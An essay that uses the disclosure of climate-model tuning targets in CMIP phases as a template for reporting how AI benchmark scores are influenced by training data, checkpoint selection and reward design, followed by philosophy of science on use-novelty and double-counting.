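# Climate-model tuning disclosure as a template for reporting AI evaluations

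## How climate models are tuned and how AI models are trained and scored

A climate model is a computer program that uses the equations of physics to simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land surface and sea ice. Some numbers in the program are uncertain, and the groups that build climate models adjust these numbers until the simulated climate agrees with chosen observations. Climate scientists call this tuning, or calibration, and an observation used this way is a tuning target. Since the mid-2010s, many climate scientists have argued that every group should publish its targets. The same argument might apply to developers of large AI models, who also adjust their models and then publish test scores as evidence of what the models can do.

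When a model reproduces a result that its makers already knew, a reader cannot tell from the output alone whether they built the match in. In *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) point out, for example, that climate modellers know how much the world has warmed since the nineteenth century and may have aimed to match it, although people often treat the match as a mark of quality. They tuned the Max Planck Institute's model to match this warming, and their paper documents how. A reader who knows this will not mistake the match for an independent test, which compares a model with data that had no influence on how it was built or chosen. Philosophers of science call such data use-novel.

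Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*, warn that a reader who does not know a model's tuning targets may mistake a fit to the data for a skilful prediction, or dismiss a real prediction as a fit.

### What a climate model computes and what it approximates

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of cells and calculates, step by step, how air, water and energy move between them. In global models the cells are typically 25 to 300 km across (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017, *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*). Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025, *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*) ran the German atmosphere model ICON-A on a fairly fine grid, with cells about 80 km across stacked in 47 layers, in time steps of six minutes. Well-established physics, chiefly the equations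 of fluid motion and the conservation of energy, mass and momentum, governs what happens at this scale.

A thundercloud a few kilometres wide is much smaller than one cell. The program holds only one temperature and one humidity for each layer of that cell, so it can't represent the cloud directly, even though the cloud reflects sunlight, traps heat and produces rain. Modellers therefore add a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of small-scale processes from the average conditions in the cell. One such formula uses a cell's humidity and temperature to estimate what fraction of it is cloudy. A more elaborate one represents all the cumulus clouds in the cell as a single average plume of warm, moist air rising from the ground. Turbulence, soil and vegetation also need parameterizations, but clouds are the hardest to parameterize.

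Scientists know some of the parameters in parameterizations much better than others. They know the acceleration due to gravity very precisely, and they can measure the rate of a chemical reaction in a laboratory, with some error. The "critical relative humidity" at which a grid cell begins to form cloud is harder to determine. Real air has no such threshold for a block 80 km wide; the parameter exists only because the model divides the atmosphere into cells. Schmidt and colleagues note that observations or finer simulations can only loosely constrain such parameters, and several of them strongly affect the simulated climate. Modellers tune these parameters.

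Hourdin and colleagues define tuning as choosing parameter values, after the model's design is fixed, to reduce some measure of the distance between its output and selected observations or theory to a minimum, or at least to an acceptable level. They add that some climate modellers dislike the word "calibration" because adjusting a parameter also compensates for often unknown faults elsewhere in the model. A good match after tuning is therefore weak evidence that the formulas are right.

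### The three levels of tuning

Tuning begins with a single parameterization. Modellers often run a single-column version of the model, one vertical stack of cells isolated from its neighbours, and compare it with field measurements or with a simulation fine enough to resolve the clouds. This takes little computation, but it is limited because in the full model each process depends heavily on the others. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) uses a single-column set-up to develop systematic search methods, and describes the traditional alternative, "hand tuning" by the developers, as ad hoc and inefficient.

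At the second level, modellers tune a whole component, such as the atmosphere or the ocean, and prescribe the inputs that other components would normally provide. For the atmosphere, they prescribe observed sea surface temperatures. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, automated this stage for a version of ICON-A. An optimization algorithm adjusted 24 parameters in simulations of two, seven, 30 and then 365 days. After each run, it measured how far quantities such as the radiation balance, precipitation and cloud water lay from their observed ranges. People still chose which quantities to match and which parameters to adjust, so even a fully automated search has a written list of targets that modellers could publish.

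The third level is the whole system, with atmosphere, ocean, land and ice coupled together. Values that worked for one component do not always work in the coupled model. Testing them also takes a long time, because the deep ocean responds so slowly that a coupled model might need many thousands of simulated years "to get to the wrong answer", as Schmidt and colleagues put it. A common compromise is to adjust the atmosphere alone and then check whether the coupled model settles at a realistic temperature. Tuning also starts again with each new version. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), which replaces ICON's cloud-physics formulas with a machine-learned scheme, states that any change to a model's physics requires retuning.

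A modelling group can fit a target without changing a parameter. For example, it might try two schemes for convection and keep the one that produces the more realistic El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. Schmidt and colleagues count such a choice as implicit tuning. Mauritsen and Roeckner suggest an even broader definition, in which tuning could cover any change partly guided by the model's own results. Those changes are harder to list, because they include years of small decisions by people who had all seen the same results.

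Modellers cannot tune a model to produce whatever climate they want, which affects how much suspicion a match with observations deserves. Many models, for example, produce a band of heavy rain on each side of the equator in the tropical Pacific. Observations do not support the pair, and adjusting parameters has not removed the error. Improving one quantity also often makes another worse.

### How the fall speed of ice crystals moves the global temperature

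The fall speed of ice crystals in high clouds shows why modellers have to tune. Several models calculate this speed with the same formula and multiply the result by an adjustable factor. Raising the factor makes crystals drop out of the clouds sooner, leaving less ice cloud. The planet then reflects less sunlight, so it absorbs more energy, but it also traps less infrared radiation, so it loses more energy to space. These effects don't fully cancel, so changing the factor shifts the planet's energy balance.

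Hourdin and colleagues plotted this for four model versions from American, German and French centres. The Earth receives a global average of about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²) from the sun, absorbs roughly 240 of them and emits nearly the same amount as infrared. Modellers can bring both the absorbed and the outgoing radiation into the observed range of 240 ± 4 W/m² by adjusting the fall-speed factor.

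A discrepancy of 1 W/m² is small beside these figures, but in a coupled model it typically changes the global mean surface temperature by about 0.5 to 1.5 K, depending on how sensitive the model is. Observed warming since the start of the industrial era had reached about 1 K by 2017, according to the same article. Cloud observations cannot rule out an error of this size, because the net cooling effect of clouds, about 20 W/m², is uncertain by several watts. Modellers therefore correct the discrepancy by adjusting parameters. In a 2014 survey, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjust parameters to obtain properties such as the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. Bonnet and colleagues, for instance, aimed for a net gain there of between 0 and 1 W/m².

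A realistic global mean temperature is therefore weak evidence for a model whose builders tuned for it. A realistic pattern of monsoon rain would be stronger evidence, provided that nobody tuned for the monsoon. Even then, tuned and untuned quantities are not fully independent. Bonnet and colleagues found that the fall-speed coefficient had a strong, non-linear influence on all the radiation, cloud and water-vapour measures they tuned for, so choosing its value to suit one quantity changes others as well. This is why Hourdin and colleagues insist that anyone comparing models on a metric must know whether some of the models were tuned to match it.

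### How developers build and score an AI model

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which take in text (and often images or sound) and produce text in reply. Such a model is a network of artificial neurons, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, correspond to the parameters of a climate model. Grundner and colleagues tuned 24 numbers, while the smaller of the two models in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a fully documented Swiss project, has 8 billion weights, and training sets practically all of them. Nobody could usefully list which weights a developer adjusted and why, but developers could still list the results they adjusted the model towards, which is what matters to someone reading its scores.

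The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a series of stages. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The first Apertus models learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and the 8-billion-weight model learned from another 4 trillion for version 1.5. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns from a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

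In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a procedure rewards the good ones and penalizes the bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from an automatic check of whether the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for preferring such checks. All its training problems could be checked unambiguously, so the developers didn't have to train a second model as a judge and worry about its errors. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another openly documented model, trained using both automatic checks and verdicts from a judging model on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

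Throughout this process, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, score them, change something and train again. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. One of the checkpoints eventually becomes the product.

The tests are mostly benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A cited metric is a benchmark score or similar measure that a developer publishes as evidence about its model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cites 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Developers report evaluations and safeguards at greater length in a system card, a document published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable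 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers dangerous capabilities, behaviour under misuse, alignment and dozens of capability benchmarks. It also states that the scores come from the final snapshot of the model unless otherwise stated.

### Three ways a score can influence the model behind it

From here on, an exposure is any route by which a cited metric influenced the model or its reported result. The comparison with climate science uses three working categories of exposure, which are not an established standard.

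Training exposure means that a model learned from a test's items, near-copies of them, or material made to resemble the test. For example, if someone posts a benchmark's mathematics questions and answers on a forum, and a developer's web crawl adds the post to the pretraining data, the model may recall answers that it appears to work out. The nearest established term is data contamination, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses when developers train a model on the same questions that appear in its evaluation. Training exposure also includes practice problems written to imitate the test.

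Selection exposure means that a developer used the metric to choose among checkpoints, variants, settings or results. *Olmo 3* describes training a series of candidates with different settings and identifying the best by their scores on an evaluation suite, alongside informal inspection. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports enough scores for readers to see how much such a choice can matter. One model solved 61.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, before reinforcement learning, and 60.4%, 61.4% and 60.4% after 10, 15 and 20 steps of it. A developer that kept the best of the three later checkpoints could truthfully report 61.4%, while one that always kept the last would report 60.4%. Of the three exposures, this one is closest to implicit tuning in climate science, where a group keeps the model version that happens to match observations.

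Reward exposure means that reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the metric itself or for a signal built like it. Suppose an automatic checker rewards a model whenever its reply stays within a requested word limit, and a benchmark later scores the model on the same thing. Even if no benchmark question appeared in the training data, the model has practised exactly what the benchmark measures, and its score may be weak evidence of how well it follows instructions that no automatic checker can verify.

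An exposure does not prove misconduct. A developer that wants a model to write working code has good reason to reward working code, much as a climate modeller has good reason to balance the model's energy budget. Several exposures can also affect the same score. For example, a model might have been pretrained on some of a programming benchmark's solutions, rewarded for passing similar tests, and then chosen over other checkpoints for its score on that benchmark, which the developer then cites.

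## What climate modellers agreed to disclose, and what they require today

The rules on what climate modellers must publish about their models come mainly from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which is organised in numbered phases. Participating groups run the same simulations, such as one of the climate since 1850, and put the output in a shared archive where researchers can compare the models. Hourdin and colleagues note that studies of this output supply much of the material in the assessment reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Groups want their models in those comparisons, so CMIP can set conditions for taking part. Its latest phase has stricter requirements for documentation in general than the previous one, but looser requirements for documenting tuning.

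### Why modellers said little about tuning in CMIP5

The fifth phase, CMIP5, did not require groups to describe their tuning. In the best cases, according to Hourdin and colleagues, a group explained its strategy in one of the papers that introduced its model. They cite five such papers from German, American and French centres, including two on the model of the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) in France. Judging by their titles, one is about how the atmospheric grid affects the model's climate, and the other is about revised formulas for clouds and convection. Someone who wanted to know whether IPSL had tuned its model to match rainfall would have had to guess that these papers might include the answer.

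Modellers had recognized the need for tuning since at least the 1970s, and Hourdin and colleagues suggest two reasons why they said so little about it. Many may have seen tuning as an "unavoidable but dirty part of climate modeling", closer to tinkering than to science and not worth recording in a journal. Some may also have feared that explaining it would help people who dispute projections of climate change. The article gives no evidence for either reason, though several of its fifteen authors had tuned models themselves and knew the community well.

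CMIP5 did try to collect other information about models. Before then, users had relied on published papers, websites, internal documents and personal contacts, according to CMIP's task team on model documentation. For CMIP5, software developers built a common format for describing models and simulations. The Earth System Documentation (ES-DOC) team later took over this work. Its 2017 plan, *Formal documentation for CMIP6*, reports that much of the software for entering the information arrived late, and the software for using it even later. Users were confused, and quality control came later still, although the system did capture some excellent information.

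### What 23 modelling centres said about their tuning

A survey in August and September 2014 gave the first broad picture of how groups tuned their models, shortly before a workshop on tuning in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, Germany. Twenty-three centres replied, including most of the major ones. Each sent a single set of answers, usually after several people had discussed them. All but one centre adjusted parameters.

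Hourdin and colleagues report that most centres tuned at more than one level. 83% adjusted parameters in a model of the atmosphere and land alone, and 74% did so in a coupled model under 1850 conditions. Fewer used a single-column model (44%) or a coupled model under present-day conditions (39%). Almost half tuned the ocean on its own.

The centres rated the importance of 26 possible metrics. The net flow of energy at the top of the atmosphere was decisive for 70% of centres. The next highest was global mean surface temperature, at 26%. Eight of the metrics were decisive or very important to at least 35% of centres. Modellers disagreed about whether to use historical warming, but Hourdin and colleagues describe the goals overall as fairly uniform.

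To reach these goals, centres mostly adjusted how their models represent clouds. About two thirds frequently changed the formulas for how droplets and ice crystals form and fall, and about half frequently changed those for convection or for the cloudy fraction of a grid cell. Many occasionally changed the reflectivity of snow and sea ice, ocean mixing, or the drag of mountains on the wind. Twenty-nine percent adjusted every parameterization on the survey's list at least occasionally.

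All the centres surveyed agreed, at least somewhat, that tuning in general was justified, and 91% accepted tuning for global mean temperature or the global radiation balance. Support was lower for atmospheric circulation (74%) and the extent or volume of sea ice (70%), and only 52% accepted tuning for climate variability. A user might reasonably assume that a model's makers had tuned its energy balance, but could not infer whether they had tuned its variability.

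Hourdin and colleagues acknowledge a self-selection bias, because the centres that replied were attending a meeting about tuning. The bias probably affects the opinions more than the practices. Centres that disapproved of tuning, or preferred not to discuss it, had less reason to attend, so the unanimous support may be exaggerated. The bias is less likely to explain why 22 of 23 centres adjusted parameters, since most of the major centres replied.

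Even an unbiased survey would be of limited use to someone working with a particular model. If 70% of centres treat the energy balance as decisive, a user would still have to ask the centre that built the model whether it also tuned for Arctic sea ice.

### What the modellers recommended for CMIP6

Hourdin and colleagues recommended that every group in the next phase, CMIP6, document its tuning strategy and targets, with separate descriptions of how it tuned individual parameterizations, components and the whole system. They also recommended that the archive refer users to this document when they access the data. They had complained that researchers who compare many models often ignore tuning, and a notice attached to the data is harder to miss than a paragraph in a journal article.

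For the components, groups would explain how much weight they gave to two types of metric. Performance metrics measure how close the simulated climate comes to the observed one, for example in average rainfall. Process-oriented metrics test whether the model gets its results for the right reasons, such as whether its clouds change correctly with the surrounding air circulation. A model can do well on performance metrics because two errors cancel, and process-oriented metrics are more likely to expose this. Groups would also report conflicts between levels. For example, detailed cloud simulations might support one range of values for the fall speed of ice crystals, while the energy balance of the full atmosphere requires a value outside it. A user would want to know which the group preferred.

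For the whole system, Hourdin and colleagues wanted groups to pay particular attention to the energy balance, and to say whether tuning the components separately produced it or whether they had to make a final adjustment after coupling them. They also recommended that groups describe how far they used the observed twentieth-century temperature trend, and note any adjustments to forcings or feedbacks. A forcing is an outside influence on the energy balance, such as greenhouse gases or the particles in air pollution, and a feedback is a response of the climate that amplifies or weakens the resulting warming.

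At every level, a group would report any parameter that it struggled with or had to push to its limits to correct a particular fault. This helps other developers as well as users. If a model produces realistic rainfall only when one parameter takes an implausible value, the formula containing that parameter probably needs replacing.

A more demanding proposal was to publish two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. A group could change a parameter that affects how strongly the model warms, keep it within the plausible range, and retune the other parameters towards the same targets. Users would then see how much the projected warming depends on a choice that the targets don't determine, which no written description of tuning can show.

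Schmidt and colleagues, who examined practice at six American centres, set a lower minimum for disclosure. They asked groups to list the targets they had tuned for and explain clearly how they had used historical trends. The list would show readers which matches with observations the modellers had deliberately sought, but it would not reveal strained parameters or cancelling errors.

Hourdin and colleagues asked groups to publish their tuning choices but left the choices to each group, because they did not want all centres to tune to the same targets. Observations cannot identify one best set of parameters, so different choices are legitimate, and the spread between models gives some indication of how uncertain the science is. If every centre adopted the same combination of metrics, the models would agree more closely, but the uncertainty would be just as large and harder to see.

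### The CMIP6 form

ES-DOC included tuning in its documentation for CMIP6. Its plan describes separate forms for eight parts of the climate system, such as the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice, and one for the model as a whole. The team expected people to compare tuning, among other properties, between models. Under the plan, each data file would also link to the full documentation, which is close to what Hourdin and colleagues had requested.

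The team tried to reduce the work by letting specialists complete the form for their own part of the model and letting groups start from their CMIP5 descriptions. Each institute would also appoint an officer to deal with ES-DOC. But according to the plan, describing the model is the most demanding part of the documentation, with dozens of properties to fill in.

The form for the whole model has 85 properties, 42 of them required. ES-DOC (2018) placed six under the heading "Tuning Applied":

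| Field | What the group enters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The main targets and the reasons for them; the weight of performance metrics against process-oriented ones; conflicts with the tuning of individual parameterizations; parameters pushed to their limits | Required |
| Global mean metrics used | A list of the global averages used in tuning | Optional |
| Regional metrics used | A list of regional averages and features, such as ocean circulation | Optional |
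| Trend metrics used | A list of observed trends, such as that of the twentieth century | Optional |
| Energy balance | Whether the group balanced energy in the separate components or when coupling them | Required |
| Fresh-water balance | The same for fresh water | Required |

The description field closely follows the wording of Hourdin and colleagues, including the struggle with a parameter and the phrase about pushing it to its limits. A group that answered it conscientiously would disclose most of what Hourdin and colleagues recommended. But the answer is free text, so one group might write a page and another a sentence, and the answers would be hard to sort or compare.

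The three optional lists would have been easier to compare. They include the use of historical trends, which Hourdin and colleagues and Schmidt and colleagues had both singled out for disclosure. A group that treated the twentieth-century trend as a main target should have mentioned it in the required description anyway, but a group that only checked the trend occasionally, and changed its approach when the trend looked wrong, could leave it out of both the description and the lists.

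The trend field accepts any number of entries, including none, so a blank could mean either that the group used no trends or that it skipped the question. A required field that accepted "none" as an answer would have removed this ambiguity.

There is no separate field for adjustments to forcings or feedbacks, and groups did not have to list the parameters they changed. The missing parameter list matters less, because a user judging whether a match with observations is an independent test needs to know the tuning target, whichever parameter the group adjusted to reach it. A parameter list would also miss implicit tuning.

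A group that completes the form must fill in the fields marked "required", but that label does not by itself oblige the group to submit a form. CMIP's task team on model documentation later judged that the ES-DOC effort in CMIP5 and CMIP6 had "mixed results". The team did not report how many groups completed the forms, and it was judging documentation in general, so its verdict is weak evidence about the tuning section.

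A blank form online does not show whether a modelling group completed one. In February 2018, for example, ES-DOC generated an empty notebook for CIESM, a model from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The notebook is a template for the modellers to fill in, with publication switched off by default. The group may well have submitted a completed version.

### What IPSL's choice of one parameter looks like in print

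A group can disclose much more than the name of a tuning target, as the previous section's example of ice-crystal fall speed shows. Hourdin and colleagues plotted the effect of this speed on global radiation in four model versions. Two of them are versions of IPSL's CMIP5 model that differ in how they represent clouds, convection and the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The modellers ran each version for several years at a range of fall speeds, and the plot marks the value that IPSL kept.

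Readers can therefore tell that the model's global radiation is realistic because modellers fitted it, and see what would have happened with other values.

The article also plots the effect of clouds on radiation at each latitude. The plots show that an adjustment made to tune the global average also changes the pattern from the equator to the poles. A user who knew only that global radiation was a target might have treated that pattern as an independent test, although it partly depends on the same adjustment.

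When the modellers repeated the experiments with more recent versions of the code, the parameter values they had kept for CMIP5 no longer fully balanced the energy budget. A published parameter value is therefore useful only if the reader knows exactly which version of the model it belongs to.

Modellers need to describe the tuning target with the same care. The satellite dataset that the article uses for comparison has been adjusted so that the Earth's energy budget nearly balances. A modeller who matches it is partly matching theory, so describing the target only as "satellite observations" would be incomplete.

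Hourdin and colleagues chose this parameter as an illustration, and a full account of IPSL's tuning would have to cover many more. They also reproduce a diagram of eight adjustable cloud processes in the German atmosphere model ECHAM, including how quickly cloud water turns to rain and how much surrounding air mixes into a convective cloud. Describing each as thoroughly as the fall speed would take a long paper, which helps explain why the ES-DOC form is limited to a summary.

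### CMIP7 requires documentation but not a description of tuning

The seventh phase, CMIP7, is now under way. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out its experiments. CMIP has replaced the long CMIP6 questionnaire with a shorter basic description of each model, the Essential Model Documentation (EMD), which is compulsory.

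Hassell and Levavasseur (2024) drafted the first version of *Essential Model Documentation (EMD) for CMIP7* for comment in June 2024. They argued that the documentation would be useful only if it existed for every model. A group therefore could not publish its data in the Earth System Grid Federation, CMIP's shared archive, until it had supplied the EMD. According to CMIP (2024), the CMIP Panel, which oversees the project, made this decision in consultation with the community.

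The draft has no field for tuning. For the model as a whole, it covers details such as the name, version, simulated components, calendar and release year, along with a short description and references to published work. For each component, it also includes the location of the source code, the connections to other components and a description of the grid, sometimes down to the thickness of the top layer.

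The nearest substitute would be the source code, if a group publishes it. A reader might find the final value of the ice fall-speed factor there, but probably not which observations the group was trying to match. Hassell and Levavasseur also allow a component's description to include simple questions, such as whether emissions or concentrations drive its aerosols. A question about tuning would fit there, but they do not suggest one.

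Version 1.0 followed in December 2025. According to the published summary of *Essential Model Documentation (EMD)* (2025), the EMD should help people who use model output without "imposing burdensome requirements" on those who provide it. The technical specification for its top-level form, which CMIP (2026) generated in February 2026, requires seven fields: the model's name, family, calendar, release year, simulated components, component records and references. Three more are optional, and none of the ten is about tuning. One of the optional fields is an overview of the model, where a group could most easily mention its tuning targets.

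The current submission process has no separate place for tuning either. CMIP's *Submission Guide* divides it into four stages, in which groups register grid cells, complete grids, model components and then the whole model. CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* describes nine types of record, covering grids, components, families of related models and the connections between components. It says users should be able to search these records for every model with an ocean grid finer than half a degree, for example, but they could not search them for every model whose makers did not tune to historical warming.

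CMIP enforces its documentation requirements. On 4 June 2026, CMIP (2026) told modelling groups that the archive was ready for CMIP7 data, and that they had to finish registering their grids and models before publishing any. According to CMIP's guidance for modellers, software checks each submission and then a person reviews it. The guidance also sets detailed technical rules, such as a four-mebibyte minimum for the blocks in which a file stores its main variable.

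Tuning would be much harder to check. CMIP expects a volunteer to spend about five minutes on each review, which might be enough to notice an inconsistent grid or a missing reference, but not to establish which observations a group had looked at during years of development. A tuning field could make groups report those observations, but CMIP would largely have to trust the reports.

Groups can still describe their tuning elsewhere. The guidance for modellers directs anyone who wants more detail to the references cited in the EMD, and CMIP's general guidance encourages groups to submit papers describing their models to a special issue of the journal *Geoscientific Model Development*. Some of these kinds of papers are very informative. For example, Mauritsen and Roeckner explain how they tuned the Max Planck Institute's model to historical warming, which is what a user of that model is most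 likely to ask about.

However, such papers vary in quality, and CMIP7 does not require the cited references to discuss tuning. ES-DOC's plan for CMIP6 had already noted that published papers rarely document the full current state of a model and generally concentrate on its new features. The 2024 draft of the EMD mentioned separate ES-DOC documentation as another source of detail, but the summary of version 1.0 refers only to cited references and "other external sources".

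CMIP7 therefore requires groups to disclose their models' grids and components as a condition of publishing data, but not their tuning. CMIP6 came closer to mandatory disclosure of tuning because it required three answers about it, though how many groups gave them is uncertain.

One possible reason is the design of the EMD, in which dozens of models can share the record of a single ocean grid and software can check much of that record. An account of tuning, by contrast, applies to one version of one model, so somebody has to write a new one each time. Still, the minimum that Schmidt and colleagues proposed would add only a list of targets and a statement about historical trends to the last of the four stages, which is a small burden compared with the grid descriptions that groups already have to supply.

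## Why it matters whether a result was used to build the model

The proposals to publish tuning targets assume that a match with observations is weaker evidence for a model when its makers aimed for that match. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1840s, when William Whewell held that a theory must be true if it correctly predicts a surprising result. John Stuart Mill replied that it was strange for scientific thinkers to give such predictions much weight. Philosophers still disagree about whether, and why, using a result to build a theory makes it weaker evidence for that theory. But even those who see nothing wrong with using the same data to build and test a model need to know how its makers used the data.

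### Use-novelty, double-counting and novelty in time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls evidence use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit that evidence. Mayo (2014) describes double-counting in general terms as using data to construct or select a hypothesis that fits them, then citing the same data as evidence for the hypothesis. Because selection counts, a climate group that keeps whichever version of its model matches the observations, and then cites the match as evidence for the model, has double-counted even if it never adjusted a parameter.

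Neither definition depends on when the evidence became known. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, two influential philosophers of science, understood novelty as temporal, meaning that nobody knew about the evidence when the theory first appeared. Evidence that is not temporally novel can still be use-novel. When Einstein published general relativity, astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, but Einstein did not use this fact to construct his theory, and most people regard it as strong evidence. Conversely, a week-old AI benchmark is not use-novel for a model if the developer used it to decide which checkpoint to release.

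Checking whether a result came after the theory or model is still a useful safeguard, because scientists cannot tailor their work to an observation that does not exist yet. If they already knew the result, it can be hard to establish whether they tailored their work to it, perhaps without realising.

The strictest position is the null support thesis, which holds that evidence gives no support to a theory built to fit it. The philosopher Ronald Giere defended it by arguing that such evidence never had a chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson answered with a counterexample in which someone draws a ticket 1,000 times from an urn of black and white tickets, replacing it each time. They get black 620 times and conclude that about 62% of the tickets are black. The draws obviously support this hypothesis, even though the person built it from them.

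Most of the remaining debate is about predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to accommodate it. Strong predictivists think prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivists think it is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the weak version plausible. One person watches 99 coin tosses that show no apparent pattern, recites the results, and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, because 99 correct predictions suggest that this person has some way of knowing the results. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses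 alternate between heads and tails. Both people now predict tails, and the second has little or no advantage, because anyone can see the pattern. Prediction mattered in Maher's version because it gave people evidence that they could not get from the tosses themselves.

### Whether data that set a parameter also support the theory

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, accepts that scientists may use data to build theories, but limits what those data can then support. His main example is the nineteenth-century theory that light is a wave. The theory does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, so a scientist has to measure it. One way is to shine the light through two slits and measure the distance X between the central bright band on a screen and the next one. If the slits are a distance d apart and the screen is a distance D away, the wavelength is

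λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

The scientist now has a more specific theory that includes the wavelength. Apart from measurement error, anyone who already accepts that light is a wave has conclusive reason to accept this version. But the measurement gives a doubter no reason to accept that light is a wave, because the scientist assumed it when calculating the wavelength.

Worrall compares this with a creationist who explains fossils by saying that God put bone-like objects in the rocks in 4004 BC. The creationist uses each new fossil to specify which objects God included, so the resulting theory fits the fossil record perfectly. The fossils support this version over other versions of creationism, but they don't support creationism itself.

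Worrall argues that a result can support a general theory in two ways. First, once other results have been used to fill in the theory's details, it may predict a new one, such as the pattern that sodium light makes after passing through a single slit. Second, the result may follow naturally from the theory's central idea. For example, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy needed an extra circle of just the right size to reproduce this. In Copernicus's system it happens whenever the Earth overtakes Mars, so it supports his system even though astronomers had known about it for centuries.

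On this view, a realistic energy balance supports a climate group's choice of ice fall speed, provided the rest of the model is sound, but doesn't support the model's account of clouds. Similarly, if a developer trains an AI model on a benchmark's answers, a high score shows that the model can give those answers, but not that it can solve other problems of the same kind.

Alan Musgrave objected that this makes a theory's support depend on the biography of the scientist who developed it. If two scientists arrived at the same theory and only one used a certain result, that result would support the theory only for the other. Worrall replies that what matters is whether the underlying theory gives a reason for the parameter's value, and the answer is the same for both scientists. If the theory gives none, a scientist who guesses the right wavelength is lucky, and the match doesn't support the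 wave theory. If it does give a reason, the result supports the theory even if one scientist missed that reason and set the parameter from data. This is a good reply, but it means that a list of tuning targets only partly answers Worrall's question. The list shows which observations a group used, not whether the model would have matched them anyway.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reject the claim that data used to calibrate a model cannot support the general theory behind it. They use the Bayesian account of evidence, in which data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the two probabilities, measures how strong the support is.

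Steele and Werndl's simplest example is a model in which a quantity y changes with time t along a straight line, y = αt + β, plus random error. If α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, the model has 16 versions. Calibrating the model means comparing these versions with the data, and versions that make the data more probable gain support over the others. The same comparison therefore calibrates the model and confirms some of its versions. Steele and Werndl call this double-counting I and expect no one to object to it.

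In double-counting II, which is more controversial, the same data also support the straight-line model as a whole over a rival, such as the curve y = αt² + β. To compare the two models, a Bayesian calculates the probability of the data under each version of each model, then averages the results for each model, giving more weight to versions that seemed more plausible beforehand. One model can score higher because its versions fit the data better on average, or because the versions that fit were more plausible to begin with.

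Suppose two models each have four equally plausible settings. Under the first model's settings, the data have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.25. Under the second model's, they have probabilities of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.1. After tuning, both models match the data equally well, but the data favour the first by 2.5 to 1 because it can produce them under any of its settings, not just one.

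Worrall argues that in such cases some of the data fix the parameters and the rest confirm the theory, so no data are counted twice. Steele and Werndl answer that splitting the data discards information about the parameters. Their argument is stronger, but Worrall's examples remain a useful warning, because a theory that can fit any result assigns each one a low probability and so gains little support from the one that occurs.

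A more serious difficulty for Steele and Werndl is that modellers often choose which models to consider because they already know the data. They compare this with a detective who finds an expensive earring at a murder scene and names a rich guest as the most likely killer. The earring is already the reason for suspecting the guest, so increasing that suspicion because of the earring would count the same evidence twice. In Bayesian terms, a likelihood ratio of 3 would become 9. Steele and Werndl agree that this is an error, but they would avoid it by judging how plausible the models would have seemed without the data, and then counting the data once. They admit that philosophers disagree about how to make that judgement.

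Steele and Werndl also distinguish preferring one model to another from trusting either of them. To decide how far to trust a model, a Bayesian needs to know how probable the data would be if every model under consideration were wrong. That probability is very hard to estimate because nobody has described what would be true instead. They therefore accept that strong claims about climate models may often be unwarranted, but they don't attribute this to double-counting.

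### Matches that come too easily

Deborah Mayo, the philosopher who formulated the rule for double-counting, thinks use-novelty is a substitute for severe testing, which is more important. In her view, evidence supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Giere had argued that a hypothesis built to fit the data will fit them "no matter what". Mayo points out that this phrase is ambiguous. Such a hypothesis will fit whatever the data turn out to be, but that does not mean it will fit whether or not it is true.

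Her example is her students' average score on the SAT, an American university admissions test. She calculates it from their scores and gets, say, 1121. She has built the hypothesis "the average is 1121" entirely from the data, but it could hardly fit those data if it were false, so more testing would add nothing.

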